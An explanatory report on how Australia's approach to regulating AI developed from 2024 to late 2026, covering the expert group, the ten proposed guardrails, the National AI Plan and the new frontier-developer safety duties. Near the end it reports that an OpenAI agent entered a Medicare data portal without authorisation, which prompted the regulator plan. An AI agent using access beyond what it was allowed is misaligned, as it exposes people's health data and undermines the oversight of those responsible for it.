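The Australian Government described two foreign approaches to defining high-risk AI. The European Union's proposed Act, which became law in 2024, listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, policing, the courts, critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, medical devices, border control, biometric identification and emotion recognition. Canada's bill, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, left the definition of a "high-impact system" to later regulations. In the meantime, the bill's companion documents offered principles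 for judging a system's impact, including how severely it could harm someone's safety or rights.

A list lets companies prepare early. A firm that sells recruitment software, for example, can start once it sees recruitment on the list. But a list can also include harmless tools and omit dangerous new ones until someone amends it. Canada's method would have made changes easier, but companies would have had to wait for the regulations. The Conversation argues that neither a tool nor its setting determines risk by itself. Its example is knitting needles, which pose little risk in everyday life but are treated as dangerous by airport security. This argument favours assessing each use in context, as the discussion paper had proposed, though that gives companies less certainty.

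Australia did not choose between these methods. It also took no position on bans, which submitters had suggested for behavioural manipulation, social scoring and real-time, widescale facial recognition. Husic said he had "a very open mind" about bans and the definition, and would wait for the expert group's advice.

### Reactions in January 2024

Most industry and research bodies welcomed the response, but not always for the same reasons. The Business Council of Australia wanted the government to use existing laws where possible, and its chief executive, Bran Black, was pleased that the government had "heard this message", Information Age reported. Kate Pounder, chief executive of the Tech Council, said Australia already had a "sound, existing legal framework" (ChannelNews, *The Government Wants ‘Guard Rails’ On AI, Releases Report*). The Human Technology Institute (HTI), which had called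 for an overarching regulatory framework for AI, welcomed the response because the government recognised that existing laws were "inadequate". HTI's view was closer to the government's findings, but the government could still choose to use existing laws where possible, as the Business Council preferred.

The Australian Academy of Science's *Australian Government’s interim AI response a sensible first step* (2024) approved of the government's focus on avoiding unnecessary burdens for research. The Academy also wanted investment in Australian high-performance computing and a national strategy for AI in science. In *Safe and Responsible AI report welcome but action can start today* (2024), Katherine Woodthorpe, president of the engineering academy ATSE, called for faster work on mandatory guardrails and for consumer advocates to help set the risk thresholds.

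HTI noted that the government had "not yet outlined substantive changes to laws or policy" and urged it to act at once. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, called the response "a little light and a little late" in *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?* He thought the government had identified the risks but taken few concrete steps to avoid them, and he doubted that voluntary guidelines would protect that year's elections from deepfakes. He also thought it was investing too little to benefit from AI; by his figures, Britain had invested about 20 times as much with an economy about three times as large.

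The opposition's communications spokesman, David Coleman, was harsher. In the NSW Liberals' *Albanese Government's wasted year on AI* (2024), he called the response "a vanilla booklet which just kicks the can down the road" and complained that it had no timetable. He said Britain and the United States were leaving Australia behind. They were poor examples if he wanted legislation, because Britain planned to start without a statute and the United States relied mainly on an executive order.

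Public opinion gave the critics some support. University of Queensland researchers surveyed 1,141 Australians in January and February 2024, and respondents ranked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" as the top priority for government action (*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*). In a survey by the consumer group CHOICE, 77% agreed that the government should require businesses to assess the risks of AI products before release, and 69% wanted an independent assessment (*Australians want AI regulation, but the government is falling short*). The government was only considering such requirements.

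Journalists suggested to Husic that the government was moving too slowly. He replied that the whole world was still working out what to do. The European Union would rely on voluntary arrangements before its Act took effect, he said, and Canada had not finished its legislation. He said Australia would "harmonise" with other countries where it could, but denied that this meant waiting for them. He was right that neither law was in force, but both had a text that companies and critics could argue over, and Australia had no such text. When a journalist asked whether the government had begun drafting legislation, Husic said the expert group would first outline what form the guardrails would take.

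He gave much the same answer to the complaint that the plan was vague, saying that the work was complex and that he did not want to pre-empt the group's advice. That was a reasonable defence of the missing details, but a weaker one of the missing timetable, which the government could have set for the group. Information Age reported that he hoped to have both the voluntary and the mandatory rules in place by the end of 2024. At the press conference he said that the mandatory guardrails would be announced that year, but he declined to name a month for legislation when a journalist asked.

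## The expert group and what became of the promises

The government kept its first promise quickly. Its temporary expert group met on 2 February 2024, 16 days after the interim response. The group's main task was the mandatory guardrails, which reached a detailed draft seven months later but never became law.

### The expert group

In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024), Ed Husic named the group's 12 members, who came from law, ethics and technology. They were to serve until 30 June. Under the terms of reference, which the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024) quotes, they would advise the department on options for mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings. The government also stated in the terms that it intended to "establish a permanent expert advisory body", whereas in January it had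 said only that it might consider one.

Several members had already taken positions in the consultation. Ed Santow had co-written the Human Technology Institute's call for an AI Act, and Bill Simpson-Young ran the Gradient Institute, which opposed fixed risk levels. Kimberlee Weatherall and Nicolas Suzor came from ADM+S, and Toby Walsh had criticised the interim response. The others included Bronwyn Fox of CSIRO, Aurélie Jacquet, who chaired the national AI standards committee, and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. No member represented a large company, a union or a consumer group, although the engineering academy ATSE had wanted consumer advocates to help set the risk thresholds.

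Paul Fletcher, the opposition's spokesman on the digital economy, complained about the group's short life, asking how anyone could "expect serious public policy advice" from a body due to close in June, according to Cyber Daily's *Australian government stands up new expert AI group* (2024). The group seems to have continued longer than that. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) cites the terms of reference and dates the end of the group's term to September 2024. Seven months was probably long enough for the narrow job of advising on one set of duties.

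The group's advice is harder to judge because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not appear to have published it separately. The department wrote that it had developed the guardrails "in consultation with" the group. It also reported that the group agreed AI differs from other software in ways that "warrant a specific regulatory response". The agreement matters because this was one of the main disputes of 2023, but it does not show whether the members wanted a new Act or where they disagreed.

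### The September 2024 proposals paper

The department published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* in September 2024. By then the government had concluded that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Many existing laws put duties on deployers rather than developers, and dealt with harm only after it happened. Protections also varied between sectors.

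The department proposed six principles for deciding whether a use was high-risk. An organisation would consider the risk to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law.

The sixth principle was the severity and extent of those harms, including their likelihood. The 2023 draft had left out likelihood, which Google had wanted regulators to consider.

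Software that scans résumés and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk. A rostering system could be too, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The department asked whether companies also needed a list of high-risk uses, as in Europe, and whether any uses should be illegal.

A second category was general-purpose models, which the department defined very broadly as any model that people could use or adapt for a variety of purposes. It proposed applying the guardrails to all of them because nobody can foresee everything that people will do with such a model. It also asked about narrower tests, such as a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ computing operations used to train a model.

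The ten guardrails would apply to both categories.

| Guardrail | What organisations would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publish their approach to compliance, including staff roles and training |
| 2. Risk management | Identify and reduce risks before use, then watch for new ones |
| 3. Data and security | Use lawful, representative data, disclose its sources and protect the system |
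| 4. Testing | Test before release and monitor afterwards; developers of general-purpose models would also look for dangerous capabilities |
| 5. Human oversight | Enable qualified people to understand the system and intervene |
| 6. Informing people | Tell people when AI affects a decision about them or when they are dealing with AI; make their best efforts to keep AI-generated content detectable |
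| 7. Challenges | Give people a way to complain or contest a result |
| 8. Supply chain | As developers, explain the system's data, limits and risks to deployers; as deployers, report serious failures back |
| 9. Records | Keep technical records for the authorities; developers of the largest, potentially dangerous models would also disclose training runs to the government |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Demonstrate compliance before release, at intervals afterwards and after major changes |

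The list included a process for people to challenge a result and human oversight, neither of which was among the examples in the interim response. On oversight, the department accepted part of ADM+S's objection, acknowledging that involving a person in real time may be impractical or even make a system less reliable. In those cases, a developer could design the system so that someone could later review and reverse its decisions.

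The department also partly answered the question of who would carry the duties, saying each would fall on whoever could best control the risk. For example, if a retailer bought software to rank job applicants, the developer would test whether the software treated women and men differently and tell the retailer what data it was trained on. The retailer would tell applicants about the software and handle their complaints. Under the 2023 draft, which rated hiring tools as medium risk, applicants would have had no guaranteed way to contest their ranking.

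Self-assessment remained a weakness. Organisations would apply the six principles to their own systems, and the department left open whether developers could carry out their own conformity assessments. It thought this might depend at first on how many outside assessors Australia had.

The proposals paper offered three ways to put the guardrails into law. The first was to add them to existing laws sector by sector. The second was framework legislation, with common definitions and duties that existing regulators would enforce once parliament had amended the laws they administer. The third was an AI Act with its own system of monitoring and enforcement. Consultation on the paper closed in early October and drew more than 300 submissions.

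### The arguments for and against an AI Act

A Senate committee on AI adoption chose the third option. In the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), published in November, it recommended a dedicated Act for high-risk uses across the economy. It wanted the government to define high risk by principles, supplemented by a list that was open to additions and included general-purpose models. The final definition would also cover uses that affected people's rights at work.

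The committee's two opposition members, McGrath and Reynolds, disagreed. They wrote in *Dissenting report* that an AI Act should be a last resort, for gaps that amendments to existing law could not fill. They cited the Financial Services Council, which opposed extra red tape where an industry already had rules; the Governance Institute, which pointed to corporations, privacy and consumer law; and the technology group DIGI, which wanted the government to clarify existing frameworks first. They also thought the list of high-risk uses would be redundant if the principles were good enough. It may be redundant for deciding which systems the law covers, but a list also lets a company know in advance that its product is covered.

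The same senators called the government's inaction "a disgrace", given its own finding in January that existing laws were inadequate. Senator David Pocock, an independent on the committee, agreed that the government was too slow but, unlike them, wanted a bill for mandatory guardrails in the next sitting period. The government did not introduce one, and Husic left the ministry in May 2025.

The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argued against the guardrails in 2025. According to Information Age, it urged the government to pause work on them and to make new AI laws only as a "last resort". It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and raise productivity by 4.3%. McGrath and Reynolds had cited a much larger forecast, of up to A$115 billion a year. Neither figure directly measures how much of that value would be lost because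 of guardrails. If distrust was slowing the adoption of AI, as the government had argued since 2023, some guardrails might have sped it up.

### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, described existing laws as "robust" and made them the foundation of the government's approach. Each regulator would remain responsible for AI in its own field. The plan dropped the ten guardrails, though the government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

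The chapter argued that this approach was flexible and practical and used regulators' expertise. A Treasury review provided some new evidence, finding that consumer law protected buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of other goods, with only minor points to clarify. But consumer law is only one area, and the chapter did not address the broader finding of September 2024 that a sector-by-sector system leaves gaps and mostly acts too late.

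One academic told Canberra Daily that much automated decision-making is invisible, so people may not know a company has used their data to deny them a service. The proposed sixth guardrail would have required companies to tell them. The plan instead left transparency mostly to existing laws and voluntary guidance.

In March 2026 the Australian Government (2026) finally answered the Senate committee, and again relied on existing laws. It had changed some of those laws, for example by clarifying in August 2024 that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers AI-generated images. It had also ruled out a copyright exception that would have let developers mine text and data for training. It was still working on a modernised Privacy Act.

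### The voluntary standard

The government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, alongside the proposals paper. The department had written it to be consistent with the proposed mandatory guardrails, so that businesses could start on practices the law might later require. This gave companies a better reason to spend money on compliance than goodwill alone, but that reason became much weaker when the government dropped the mandatory guardrails.

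In October 2025 the National AI Centre's Guidance for AI Adoption replaced the standard. It has six essential practices and comes with resources such as policy templates that a small business can edit. This was closer to what businesses had asked for in 2023, when they complained about too many overlapping frameworks.

The promise on labelling had a similar result. In December 2025, the Centre published a voluntary guide on labels, watermarks and metadata. The Senate committee had wanted voluntary codes in place before the next federal election, held in May 2025.

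### The permanent advisory body

The government's wording on a permanent advisory body was cautious in January 2024, but Husic went on to announce one that year, and the 2024 budget included it in a A$21.6 million AI package. The government later abandoned the body. Information Age describes what happened after the budget, using documents that the Senate had ordered the government to release.

The department received 275 applications and had shortlisted 12 people by February 2025. Husic contacted them for documents, and they then heard nothing for six months. In August an official asked the office of Tim Ayres, the new industry minister, for permission to tell all applicants that the body would not go ahead. An adviser approved notifying only the 12. The selection had taken 15 months and cost A$188,337, including advertising, background checks and independent advice on the fairness of the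 process.

In case the nominees asked why, officials received talking points. They were to mention the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" and say it was prudent to reconsider how the government obtained expert advice. A government spokesperson later said a "more dynamic and responsive approach" had superseded the body. This approach centred on a new AI Safety Institute, which would test AI and look for gaps in regulation, so that the government did not rely "solely" on outside experts.

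That is a good argument for having an institute, but a weak reason not to have an advisory body as well. Testing a model requires permanent technical staff, which a part-time panel cannot provide. But outsiders on a panel can disagree with the government in public without risking their jobs. The rapid pace of AI was also no surprise in 2025, and had been one of the reasons for wanting permanent advice.

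The government announced the institute in November 2025, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, and gave it A$29.8 million over four years. The institute would monitor and test frontier models, advise regulators and ministers, and work with similar institutes abroad. In March 2026 the government said it "will not be a regulator". The interim response had not promised such a body. Good Ancestors had told the Senate committee that Australia needed one like Britain's, because the National AI Centre had to promote AI adoption as well as safety.

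### The 2026 plan for frontier developers

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese returned to mandatory rules in July 2026. His *AI in Australia's interests* announced national AI standards and an Office of AI in his department to help implement them. Most of the detail was about large data centres, whose operators would have to underwrite new power supplies and use water efficiently. He also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. Capital Brief reports that in the accompanying speech he said the government did not aim to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk".

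The plan for safety rules came after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare data portal without authorisation in June, an incident the government learned of only in September. On 10 November, Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator and make safety and security duties mandatory for frontier developers. The plan includes six duties, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Albanese said companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly.

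The AI Safety Institute would assess the models and the new regulator would enforce the rules, with "significant penalties" for companies that broke them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One was to consider changing criminal law, possibly by making it an offence for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Another, Xinhua reports, was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, in which an AI acts against its developers' or users' intentions.

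The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents. The department had raised much the same problem in 2024 when it discussed who would carry out conformity assessments.

The timetable is unclear. In July the prime minister's office expected the standards to be "legislated early next year". AAP took this as a vow to pass the law by early 2027, while Information Age and Capital Brief reported that the government would introduce a bill then, so it could pass much later. *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, from the national union federation, the ACTU, places the November duties and the regulator in the same legislation. If so, the early 2027 date might apply to them too, but EconoTimes reported on 10 November that the government had set no date for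 introducing them. The regulator was still only planned on 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

The 2026 plan regulates the companies that make the most advanced models, whereas the 2024 guardrails were mainly for risky uses of AI, whoever built the system. The 2024 proposals also covered general-purpose models and would have made their developers test for dangerous capabilities, so the government has revived part of its earlier scheme but applied it to far fewer companies. The new plan is also closer to what the Gradient Institute wanted in 2023, when it called for controls on developing frontier models and would have left most other uses to existing regulators.

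The new duties would do little for a job applicant rejected by a retailer's software. If the software used a small specialised model, neither its developer nor the retailer would be a frontier company. If it used a frontier model, the model's developer would have to submit to safety and security tests, but these might never cover how a particular product ranks résumés. The retailer would have no new duty to tell the applicant about the software or to hear a complaint. Unless the government adds rules for such uses, the applicant will depend on discrimination and privacy law, much as applicants did in June 2023.
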